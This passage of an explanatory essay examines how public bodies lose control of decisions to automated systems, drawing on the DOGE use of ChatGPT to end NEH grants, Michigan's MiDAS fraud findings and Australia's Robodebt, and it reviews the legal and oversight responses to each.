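# When AI systems take over decisions in public bodies, and how outside oversight responds

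## How a public body can lose control of its decisions to an AI system

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, flag suspected fraud, rank cases for inspection and draft official documents. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, as Caputo reports in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). They classed 445 of these, about one in eight, as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

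Adopting an AI system usually doesn't change the law. A statute still names an agency or officer to make the decision, and the decision letter still carries an official's name, but that official may not have decided what it says. Authority displacement, which can happen without anyone intending it, means that the power to settle a class of public decisions passes in practice to an AI system or its operator, and no answerable official controls the results.

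### Why agencies automate

Agencies have good reasons for wanting these systems. Officials make mistakes, and Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, trace many of them to the limits of human cognition and to the way groups reach decisions. Some of those mistakes have ended in tragedy. Officials are also inconsistent: two claimants with identical facts can get different answers from two desks. Conventional software applies one rule to both. (A chatbot, which can answer the same question differently on two occasions, fits this argument less well.)

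Caputo notes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) that research on bail suggests algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges. Caputo adds that once people find a fault in an algorithm, they can often correct it in a way they cannot with a person.

Agencies also have a large volume of material to handle. A recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles took three years to change one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Caputo uses the revision to illustrate how governments need expertise to handle complex problems, but that expertise makes their work hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. AI could help agencies get through claims and comments, and help outsiders search the resulting records.

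Schmitz and Bryson (2025) are similarly hopeful in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They think AI can make a bureaucracy more transparent, as long as humans remain accountable, staff can verify that the system is working, and the agency can still carry out the law and provide long-term stability.

All of this can be true of a system that also takes authority away from officials, because accuracy and control are separate questions. The two can still conflict, since much of the saving comes from officials spending less time on each case, and they need that time to stay in control of the decisions.

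### Formal and effective authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why someone with the right to make a decision may have little control over it. Formal authority is the legal right to decide, while effective authority, which they call real authority, is actual control over what is decided.

In one model, a principal holds the right to decide and an agent proposes a project. Each can put effort into learning which project is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent has proposed. Otherwise she approves the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly might well be worse. The agent's proposal therefore determines the decision with probability (1 − E) × e. If the principal learns enough to decide one case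 in ten herself, and the agent always has an informed proposal, the agent in effect decides the other nine.

The principal's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Here B is her gain from the project she likes best, α is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the agent's favorite, and g(E) is the effort of informing herself. A small increase in E brings her (1 − eα)B per unit of E, which she must weigh against the extra effort. As e and α approach 1, that gain approaches zero. The better the agent's proposals usually are, the less she gains by checking any one of them, so she may rubber-stamp them even if she isn't lazy.

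Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates, who care about their careers and comfort. Software has no such interests, but its vendor wants to protect revenue, and its designers may have chosen targets that differ from those in the statute. A low α can represent that mismatch. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain control when their superiors are overloaded or decisions are urgent, and both conditions are common in offices with a backlog.

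*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a similar gradual loss of control in imperial China, where emperors still made the final decisions but could not read everything. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who began as messengers came to choose which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems counted as urgent. Niu compares them to software that retrieves records, ranks them and drafts the decision for an official to sign.

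Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures where state capacity and digitalization are higher. Niu argues that capable states absorb failures out of public view. But these states may simply have fewer failures, so the comparison alone is weak evidence for that explanation.

### Where delegation ends

Agencies have always delegated decisions. A director who lets a regional office grant licenses gives up day-to-day control over each license, and people accept this because the director can still inspect the files, overturn a decision or take back the authority to grant licenses. Lawful delegation differs from displacement in that a named official keeps these powers.

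An official can remain formally in charge of an AI system but lose the power to inspect, halt or withdraw it. Inspection requires records, which the vendor may hold. Arthur Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, argues in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* that contracts determine whether an agency gets meaningful logs, notice of changes and a right to intervene. He wants every agency to state before deployment who can halt a system. To withdraw a system, an agency needs another way to do the work. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a government reliant on one provider is vulnerable if the provider goes bankrupt, loses interest in the product or uses the dependence as leverage.

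A reviewer who inspects outputs one at a time may also miss the choices that matter most. Santoro argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026) that by the time a reviewer sees a recommendation, someone has already chosen the system's objectives, data and trade-offs. The reviewer can correct a refusal without learning that the designers weighted cost control above access. To have real control, an official would also need some say in how such goals are weighted.

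### Five routes

Control can slip away in at least five ways, and a single system can combine several of them.

1. The output takes effect with no human step. A program compares two databases overnight, finds a mismatch and stops a family's payments before anyone opens the file.
2. A reviewer approves almost everything. An official signs three hundred recommended refusals in an afternoon, and the agency records each signature as human review, meaning a step in which a person checks an AI output before or after it takes effect.
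3. Staff must justify disagreeing with the system. A caseworker can accept a risk score with one click but needs a written memo and a supervisor's signature to depart from it.
4. A contractor's result binds the agency. The US government has itself found that a Medicare pilot, in which AI companies decide on prior approval for treatment, transfers decision-making authority.
5. Staff rely on a general tool that nobody has classified or monitored. An analyst pastes applications into a commercial chatbot and copies its answers into the spreadsheet from which the agency writes its letters.

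A chatbot supplied the reasons for a mass decision at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds scholarship. In early 2025 two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, came to the agency, fed grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to offer an inclusive experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because of the event's effect on Black civil rights. Ascher writes that DOGE adopted the outputs wholesale as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*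 (2026), the agency's acting chair formally cancelled the grants, relying on information from subordinates.

In May 2026, a federal judge ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the grant terminations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (McMahon, 2026). The judge also found that DOGE officials had exercised "decisive authority" over the grants without any statutory power. The government had argued that ChatGPT merely supplied context. The judge rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so the classifications were the government's own.

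So an agency can't disown an output it has adopted. But this case is only partly an example of displacement by AI. DOGE's staff took the decision away from the NEH, and the chatbot supplied labels and reasons under a test they had written.

### The legal limit, and why advice slips past it

American law limits how far a federal agency may hand its decisions to outsiders. Lawyers call such a transfer subdelegation, because Congress had already delegated the power to the agency. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, stated the rule most fully in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004).

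Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of their networks established telephone companies must share with new competitors. One question the FCC had to consider was whether lack of access would impair a competitor's service. The FCC left much of that question to state commissions and gave them almost unlimited discretion to define the relevant market. A company that disagreed with a state commission's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but had no assurance of when or whether the FCC would respond.

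The court struck down the arrangement. An agency may delegate decisions to its own subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but it needs affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it to delegate them to outside parties, whether private or governmental. The court reasoned that when an outsider decides, it is less clear who is accountable, and the outsider may pursue different goals from the agency's.

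Agencies may still use outside help. *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (Stephenson, 2021) distinguishes true subdelegation from arrangements that resemble it. An agency can make another body's consent a condition of its own approval, as a zoning board might require a homeowner to get the neighbors' agreement. It can also have a contractor gather facts, and it can take advice as long as it makes the final decision itself. The D.C. Circuit added that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" an outsider's decision and call it advice, and that vague claims of final review do not make an unlawful transfer lawful.

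In practice, that warning will seldom apply to AI systems that officially only recommend, although it seems to fit them well. One reason is that the FCC's order had openly given the states their power, so the judges did not have to say how much agreement turns advice into a rubber stamp. An agency that buys a recommendation system will also usually write into its procedures that an official decides, and an agency that runs the software on its own computers may not have involved an outside party at all.

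The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) gives agencies further support. A private company prepares the financial projections behind a charge on telecommunications carriers. The FCC reviews the projections, revises them if necessary and publishes the resulting rate, which counts as approved unless the FCC changes it within 14 days. The Court upheld this arrangement, describing the company's role as non-binding advice and the FCC as the final authority. It noted that the FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The challenge was constitutional, whereas the 2004 case concerned the reach of a statute, but an agency defending an AI contract could cite similar powers over its vendor.

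Rubber-stamping is also hard to prove, because a high rate of agreement can reflect good advice. Before 2025, NEH chairs accepted their statutory advisory council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time. In testimony that McMahon cites, a senior official explained that the chairs trusted the peer review behind those recommendations. To prove rubber-stamping, a challenger would need to know how long reviewers spent on each file and what they could see, and an applicant can't learn either from a single refusal letter.

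### Overrides, catches and appeals: an invented example

The numbers that agencies tend to have at hand can be misleading. In a simplified, hypothetical example, an agency runs 10,000 applications through an AI system, which wrongly refuses 800 people and gets the other 9,200 cases right. Human reviewers then change 200 outputs, turning 150 wrong refusals into approvals and 50 correct approvals into wrong refusals.

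Reviewers changed 200 of the 10,000 AI outputs, an override rate of 2%. They corrected 150 of the 800 wrong outputs, a catch rate of about 19%. They also added 50 errors, so 800 − 150 + 50 = 700 people are left with a wrong refusal. If 5% of them (35 people) appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 28 cases.

| Stage | People with a wrong refusal |
|---|---|
| AI output | 800 |
| After human review | 700 |
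| After appeals | 672 |

The agency could truthfully announce that its reviewers disagree with the system only 2% of the time and that it received just 35 appeals from people wrongly refused, both of which suggest that the system works well. The override rate alone can't reveal how many errors reviewers miss, because it would also be 2% if the system erred in 2% of cases and reviewers caught every error. The agency can calculate the override rate from its own logs, but to learn what share of errors reviewers catch, someone has to decide a sample of cases afresh, including cases that no reviewer changed. Few agencies would do that unprompted. The figures here only illustrate what to count; researchers have run experiments on how well real reviewers correct AI systems.

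The example doesn't settle whether the agency should have automated. If its staff would have wrongly refused 1,500 people without the system, applicants as a group are better off with it, even before any review, but the 672 still need someone with the power to find them.

### What outside overseers can do

An inspector general is a watchdog office, attached to an agency or city, with the power to audit, investigate and publish its findings. A complaint, a request from legislators or the office's own work plan can start a review. Inspectors general usually cannot order changes, so a critical report stops a system only if somebody else acts on it. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, written by legal scholars for Lawfare, treats whether these offices are equipped to oversee AI as an open question. It lists recent mass firings of inspectors general among the strains on American checks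 and balances.

Legislative notification is an agency's duty to tell the legislature about a new system or rule, often before it takes effect. The duty arises when the agency plans to adopt or change something. Unless the law makes the agency wait, notice alone does not stop the plan. To stop it, legislators must pass a statute, withhold money or use whatever power of disapproval they have.

Public reporting happens on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Its main form is the use-case inventory, a published list of the AI systems that a public body uses. Public Citizen notes that Congress made these inventories compulsory for federal agencies in a December 2022 law. An inventory informs outsiders but doesn't by itself stop an agency from using a system, and it can't include a chatbot that staff use without the agency's knowledge. Caputo would also require a file on each system's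 purpose, testing and versions, and a new public procedure whenever a software update effectively changes the rule that the system applies.

Procurement suspension is a halt to buying, using or paying for a system under a public contract. The agency can order one, and in many places the executive above it or the body that votes its budget can too, typically after a bad audit or when a contract comes up for renewal. Suspension can stop a system outright, while a milder version, renegotiation, lets the agency keep the system but demand logs, tests or a right to intervene. Suspension is weakened as a check because the power to order it often belongs to the same agency that wanted the system, and that agency may no longer have the staff to do the work by hand.

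Appeal reform changes the rules on notice, deadlines, burden of proof or review so that people can contest a decision more easily. Legislatures, courts and agencies can all make these changes, often in response to a lawsuit or a public failure. The system keeps running, and the reform helps those who use the new procedure. In the invented agency, if half of the people wrongly refused appealed instead of 5%, and the same share won, appeals would correct 280 cases instead of 28.

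A limit on expansion stops an agency from extending a system to new places, people or decisions until the agency meets a condition. Legislators can write one into a statute or a budget, or an agency can impose one on itself. The limit takes effect when someone proposes to extend the system. Existing use continues, so people already subject to the system don't benefit directly, although a condition such as an independent accuracy test may give the agency its first measured catch rate.

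## Michigan: automated fraud findings against unemployed people

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software to decide which people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. For almost two years, the software could flag a case, issue a fraud finding and demand money before any official opened the file. The agency later re-examined these findings and reversed most of them.

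The software was part of the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost about $47 million and replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better customer service, more accurate data and stronger privacy among the state's goals. The state also hoped to reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The software company FAST Enterprises configured most of the system, and the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions managed the project.

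### From a mismatch to a seized paycheck

Five claimants sued over fraud findings against them in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. In a December 2020 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the process worked.

1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with those of employers and flagged discrepancies, such as wages in a week for which someone had claimed benefits.
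2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, by post or through an online account. Claimants had 14 days to answer on paper and 10 days online.
3. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if the claimant also denied giving false information on purpose.
4. MiDAS then issued two notices and a bill. The bill covered the benefits that the agency believed it had overpaid, plus a penalty of two to four times that sum.
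5. A claimant who did not protest within 30 days received a demand for payment with interest. If she didn't pay, the state could intercept her tax refunds and then garnish her wages, which means taking part of each paycheck through her employer.

The agency created many of the discrepancies itself. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, this method would show her earning $500 in every week, including the weeks when she had no work. (Australia's welfare agency averaged income in a similar way to raise its automated debts.) One of the five plaintiffs, Khadija Cole, was notified that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each week from early April to late June 2014. Her bill was $24,530, including $18,824 in penalties.

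MiDAS also lacked some of the evidence. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation from 2017, describes records lost in the move from the old mainframe and faxed documents that MiDAS could not read. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly told the agency that he had quit his job. The agency refused him benefits for that reason, but still found him guilty of fraud afterward.

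### Why simple rules were enough

MiDAS was ordinary software that followed "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency wrote and FAST coded. The district court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Even software this simple can displace an official's authority. Claimants were accused of deceiving the agency on purpose, but the court found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent. In the cases it handled alone, nobody decided whether the claimant had intended to deceive, although the penalty depended on it and the forms carried the agency director's name under the words "authorized by".

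The officials who wrote the rules had, in a sense, decided these cases in advance by choosing to treat silence as fraud, and the director could switch the software off at any time. But those officials didn't control what the rules produced when half the file was missing, and the people in charge weren't checking. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts in a 2021 opinion in the same case that Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, testified that she had been unaware of any "issues" beyond an occasional hiccup. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice went "unheeded".

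CSG had proposed that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner make it, although an examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. Rather than leave the decision to examiners, the agency automated it. Examiners still handled some cases, but they applied the same logic trees, so a claimant who hadn't replied got the same result from an examiner as from MiDAS.

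### What the 93 percent measures

The best-known figure about MiDAS, an error rate of 93%, comes from a review that the agency carried out with the US Department of Labor in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that, of 53,633 cases flagged as fraud, reviewers had examined 22,427 and found no fraud in 20,965. The computer had decided the reviewed cases without staff involvement, and they were not a random sample of all fraud findings.

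In August 2017 the state finished re-examining every unappealed finding from the period. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports lower rates.

| Cases re-examined | Number | Fraud finding reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer only, full review (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
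| Computer, then an investigator (2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

If the full review included the first batch, the reversal rate in the remaining computer-only cases was about 74%. So 85% is the better figure for the findings MiDAS made alone, and 93% covers only the cases the state checked first. The state reversed nearly half of the findings in cases that reached an investigator. That much lower rate may mean that staff removed some false findings, or that they received stronger cases to begin with.

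The reviews covered 49,910 people, some with several cases. In *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019), the State of Michigan said it had reversed findings against nearly 40,000 people.

A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The state maintained that most of these people had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat. Its own interim figures make that hard to establish. In Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers cases with some staff involvement, 72% of reversals came from wage averaging. The Department of Labor had disallowed that method, and many employers never supplied weekly wage figures. Without those figures, the agency couldn't prove either fraud or an overpayment.

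### Who intervened, and what they changed

Administrative law judges, who hear appeals against agency decisions, saw the problem first. In April 2014, six months after the launch, one judge threw out the finding against Kester and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Other judges wrote similar decisions that summer. Each ruling cleared only one claimant, and the software kept issuing findings under the same rules.

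Outsiders could also see a change in the totals. Michigan Public (2015) reported in July 2015 that the agency had established more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average. A legal-aid advocate told the station that the computer was in effect deciding who was guilty.

The agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015. Moffett-Massey testified that she acted after employees told her that MiDAS was finding fraud in matters such as late filing. The plaintiffs attributed the change to the Department of Labor, which helps pay for state unemployment programs and sets conditions on the money. But the district court found that the earliest correspondence between the agency and the department about the issue dated from September, a month after the automated findings stopped.

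In its letter, the department said that fraud findings required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make them. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. In November the department formally found a violation. Federal pressure therefore made the practice hard to resume, though it didn't end it. The ban on wage averaging and the joint review also led to many of the reversals.

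Michigan's Auditor General, whose office audits state agencies much as an inspector general would, reported twice in 2016. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes the February audit. Auditors found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they heard on appeal, and that the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that in April auditors told the agency to gather more information before finding fraud and to explain its accusations better. Both audits came after the shutdown and were useful mainly as evidence. The district court later relied on the April report when it rejected the agency's claim that its forms were clear.

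The 93% figure became public in December 2016 and got a quicker response. US Representative Sander Levin, who had requested the inquiry, demanded a review of all the remaining cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Within weeks the state agreed and reassigned Moffett-Massey. Levin also wanted an audit of the fund that received penalties and interest. The fund had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The state had a financial interest in the penalties, though that alone doesn't show that anyone tolerated false findings for the money.

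That same month the legislature passed a bill that became a law barring the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. The penalties took longer to change. A statute had set the 400% rate, so the agency could not lower it on its own, as its parent agency's director pointed out in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan* gives the later rates as 100% of the overpayment for a first case and 150% for a second. At the new rate, Cole's penalty would have been $4,706.

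Meanwhile, in the federal lawsuit *Zynda v. Arwood*, Judge Robert Cleland ordered the state on January 11, 2017, to stop collecting from anyone with a fraud finding from the MiDAS period until staff had individually reviewed the case, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The state settled in early February. The news site Bridge Michigan found that after the order, the agency was still taking about $200 a week from the wages of Jason Doss, a Ford worker. It did so again the day after the settlement, by which time it had taken more than $14,000 from him.

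### Why the right of appeal failed

Michigan claimants had generous appeal rights on paper. They could ask the agency to reconsider, appeal to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, go to an appellate commission and then take the case to a state court. Those who appealed fraud findings usually did well, as the 8% figure shows. But appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7%, while 62,784 went unappealed. When the state re-examined the unappealed cases, it reversed about 70% of them.

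Many people never saw the accusation. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in 2018 that some questionnaires went to dormant online accounts. Claimants who had found work had little reason to log in, and the email alerts didn't indicate that anything important was waiting. Under the *Zynda* settlement, the agency promised to send fraud findings by post as well as email and to make all reasonable attempts to reach people. That would help someone with a forgotten account, but it would have done less for Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, who had chosen paper mail and then moved. The post office returned several letters to the agency, which kept collecting from her wages and tax refunds. To reach people like her, the agency would have to treat returned mail as failed notice and try again before collecting.

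Even claimants who opened the letters often couldn't tell what they were accused of doing. The questionnaire referred to "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" without giving the agency's grounds for suspicion or warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. The later notice explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but on fraud it said only that the claimant's actions "indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information", which gave an honest person nothing specific to rebut. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency undertook to revise its forms in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The work was slow, and nearly six years later the agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023) listed a partnership with Civilla, a Detroit non-profit, to rethink the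 language of its letters.

Claimants who missed the letter could end up owing money because the finding became final after 30 days. The notices didn't mention that claimants could appeal late if they had good cause. Some learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund. One of them, Michelle Davison, won a late appeal in May 2017, more than two years after the finding. The settlement kept collection on hold while an appeal was pending, but this didn't help people who didn't know they should appeal. In May 2023, judges on the Michigan Court of Appeals still disagreed, in *Scott v Dep't of Labor & Economic Opportunity* (2023), about a claimant who argued that her notices were inadequate and that she had good cause to appeal late.

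By counting silence as proof of intent, the agency had also shifted the burden of proof to claimants, who had to establish their innocence, sometimes years after the event and without the documents. The new law requires a person to verify a fraud finding, but a person who applied the old logic trees would reach the old result, so the work required before verification matters more. According to the agency, trained staff have investigated each fraud case since August 2015 and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The settlement also requires wage records that staff can assign to particular weeks, so the agency can no longer fill a gap in its evidence with an average.

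Automatic re-examination helped people whose deadlines had already passed, which none of these changes would have done. It was the only remedy that didn't depend on claimants having read their mail, because the state reopened their cases without waiting for them to ask. The state reversed about 44,000 findings, roughly nine times the number of cases that appeals had resolved, whatever the outcome. It also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, as WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases* reports, and began refunding $20.8 million. But re-examination came late and took a lot of staff time, and in 2019 the state was still looking for about 500 people it owed refunds.

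### The agency's defense, and who was paid

The agency's officials argued that they had no reason to think federal rules forbade automated fraud decisions, because such decisions were unprecedented. They also pointed out that claimants had several chances to respond before losing any money. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit accepted much of this second argument. The four plaintiffs who remained by then had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them, and the state took their money months or years later. The court held that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, so the plaintiffs could not sue the two supervisors personally. It didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, though the district court had ruled in 2021 that they were inadequate.

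Some of the evidence also favored the agency. Someone had opened the online account of the lead plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she testified that she had probably seen the documents. Mendyk admitted reporting the wrong wages, though she called it a mistake. Better letters wouldn't have helped everyone. Still, the agency's defense was based on what a careful claimant could have done, and the re-examination showed that claimants rarely managed it.

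Claimants had more success against the state itself. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action filed in 2015, the state argued that no law allowed people to sue it for damages over this kind of harm. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument 4 to 3 in July 2022. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote for the majority that an unenforceable right is "a mere hope", Michigan Public (2022) reported. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

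More than 3,000 people were due a share, according to Bridge Michigan. That was about one in thirteen of the people who had fraud findings against them reversed by the state. The judge praised the lawyers for winning at least full repayment for everyone they could represent under the limits the Supreme Court had set. One limit was a filing deadline, which had already excluded one of the three named plaintiffs.

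### Automated checks since 2015

Michigan kept MiDAS for other work, including flagging suspicious claims. Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that these flags were still delaying or invalidating claims during the pandemic. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that if a claim had conflicting information, MiDAS could open an issue on it and send a fact-finding questionnaire. The law on human verification applies to findings of fraud, so a claimant can still lose income while waiting for a person to review a flag.

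Auditors later criticized the agency for being too lenient. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, they found that it had set fraud penalties too low at least 49% of the time and might have missed $840 million. They blamed faulty programming in the same software. Being criticized as both too harsh and too lenient gives the agency a reason to automate again.

Julia Dale (2023), then the agency's director, cited the 93% error rate in a December 2023 letter to the Auditor General and reported that the state had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement system for $78 million. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) gave 2025 as the date for full operation. In May 2025 the agency said its modernization was still under way, and it is unclear whether the new system had taken over fraud checks by late 2026. Collection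 of overpayments, including those from the pandemic, was set to resume after a judge ended a pause, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025), which also reports that the agency promised clear guidance to anyone it expected to repay.

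## Australia: automated welfare debts and payment cancellations

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used averaged income figures to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people who had received benefits. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The scheme became known as Robodebt, and the government has since admitted that debts based on averaging alone had no proper legal basis. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) gives these figures and calls the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

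A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, examined Robodebt in 2022 and 2023. During the inquiry, another automated system was unlawfully cancelling job seekers' payments, and it continued to do so for a year after the commission reported.

### How averaging created debts

The government had reason to look for overpayments because people on benefits sometimes misreport their earnings, by mistake or on purpose. The 2015 budget included a package to improve fraud prevention, debt recovery and the assessment of payments. Ministers expected it to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching reported income against the tax office's records of what employers had paid.

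A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figure could cover a whole year. The department's system divided that figure evenly across the period it covered and compared the result with what she had reported.

Suppose that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150. (These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) A student has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year, or $26,000 in total. Averaging produces a debt in three steps:

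- $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 of assumed income in every fortnight
- ($1,000 − $150) × 0.5 = $425 of supposed overpayment per fortnight
- $425 × 13 = $5,525 of debt

She owes nothing. The same calculation would have given the correct debt for someone who earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight all year and reported none of it, but many people on benefits have casual or short-term jobs. The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter': Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reports that the judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement said this should have been "obvious" to the government.

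Once the system flagged a mismatch, the recipient had to explain it. If she didn't, the department recorded a debt and could deduct it from later benefits, take her tax refund or recover money from her bank account. The student in the example would need payslips or bank statements, perhaps several years old, to show that she had earned nothing in the earlier fortnights. The department could have asked her employer for the dates and amounts, as its staff had often done before 2015, but the scheme was meant to avoid this slow work.

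As in Michigan, the system could reach a result without anyone judging whether the evidence supported it. When people did not respond, Australia's agency treated that as proof that they owed the money, much as Michigan's had treated it as proof of dishonesty.

### Why it took four years to stop

In late 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its own lawyers about the idea. They advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A memo to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that new legislation would be needed. By early March, the draft Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was required and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme, so Parliament never had a bill on averaging to debate.

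The Commonwealth Ombudsman had the first good opportunity to intervene from outside. An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies and, like an inspector general in the United States, can publish findings but not enforce them. A written answer published by the Parliament of Australia shows that the office received 331 complaints about the automated debts in the five months to March 2017. It opened an investigation on its own initiative and published *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that April. (Centrelink is the service that pays benefits.)

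The report criticized the department's planning, testing and risk management. According to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017), it also said that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt". That could be true when a recipient entered her pay for each fortnight, but otherwise the system averaged her pay. The report did not address whether debts based on averaging were lawful.

One reason is that officials kept evidence from the investigators. The New Daily (2023) reported that, at the royal commission, senior assistant ombudsman Louise Macleod saw emails about the scheme's possible illegality that the department had never given her office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later found, in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary at Social Services, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading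 the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer the case to prosecutors, because it judged that the admissible evidence could not prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt.

But the Ombudsman's office had drafted a passage on the scheme's legality and left it out of the published report. The royal commission found that the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, could have included the passage and had taken none of the steps available to get the legal question resolved. According to The Canberra Times, the commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because the scheme's supporters could use the report to deflect criticism.

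The department had accepted all eight of the report's recommendations, which concerned usability, transparency and fairness. In a follow-up in April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on them. The government gave up averaging seven months later. The process was unlawful regardless of the improvements the office had been monitoring.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against welfare decisions, reached the legal question sooner. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that the department had to prove a debt and that averaged income did not prove one. Other rulings also rejected averaging. The department appealed none of these rulings and kept using the method for everyone else. Each ruling at this level of the tribunal settled only one person's case, and the tribunal did not publish it. By not appealing,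 the department avoided a public decision from a higher level of the tribunal.

Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, but the department recalculated the debt as zero before a judge could rule. Deanna Amato brought a second case. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaged tax data alone. On November 27 it consented to court orders declaring that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed the money.

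### What the royal commission found, and what people were paid

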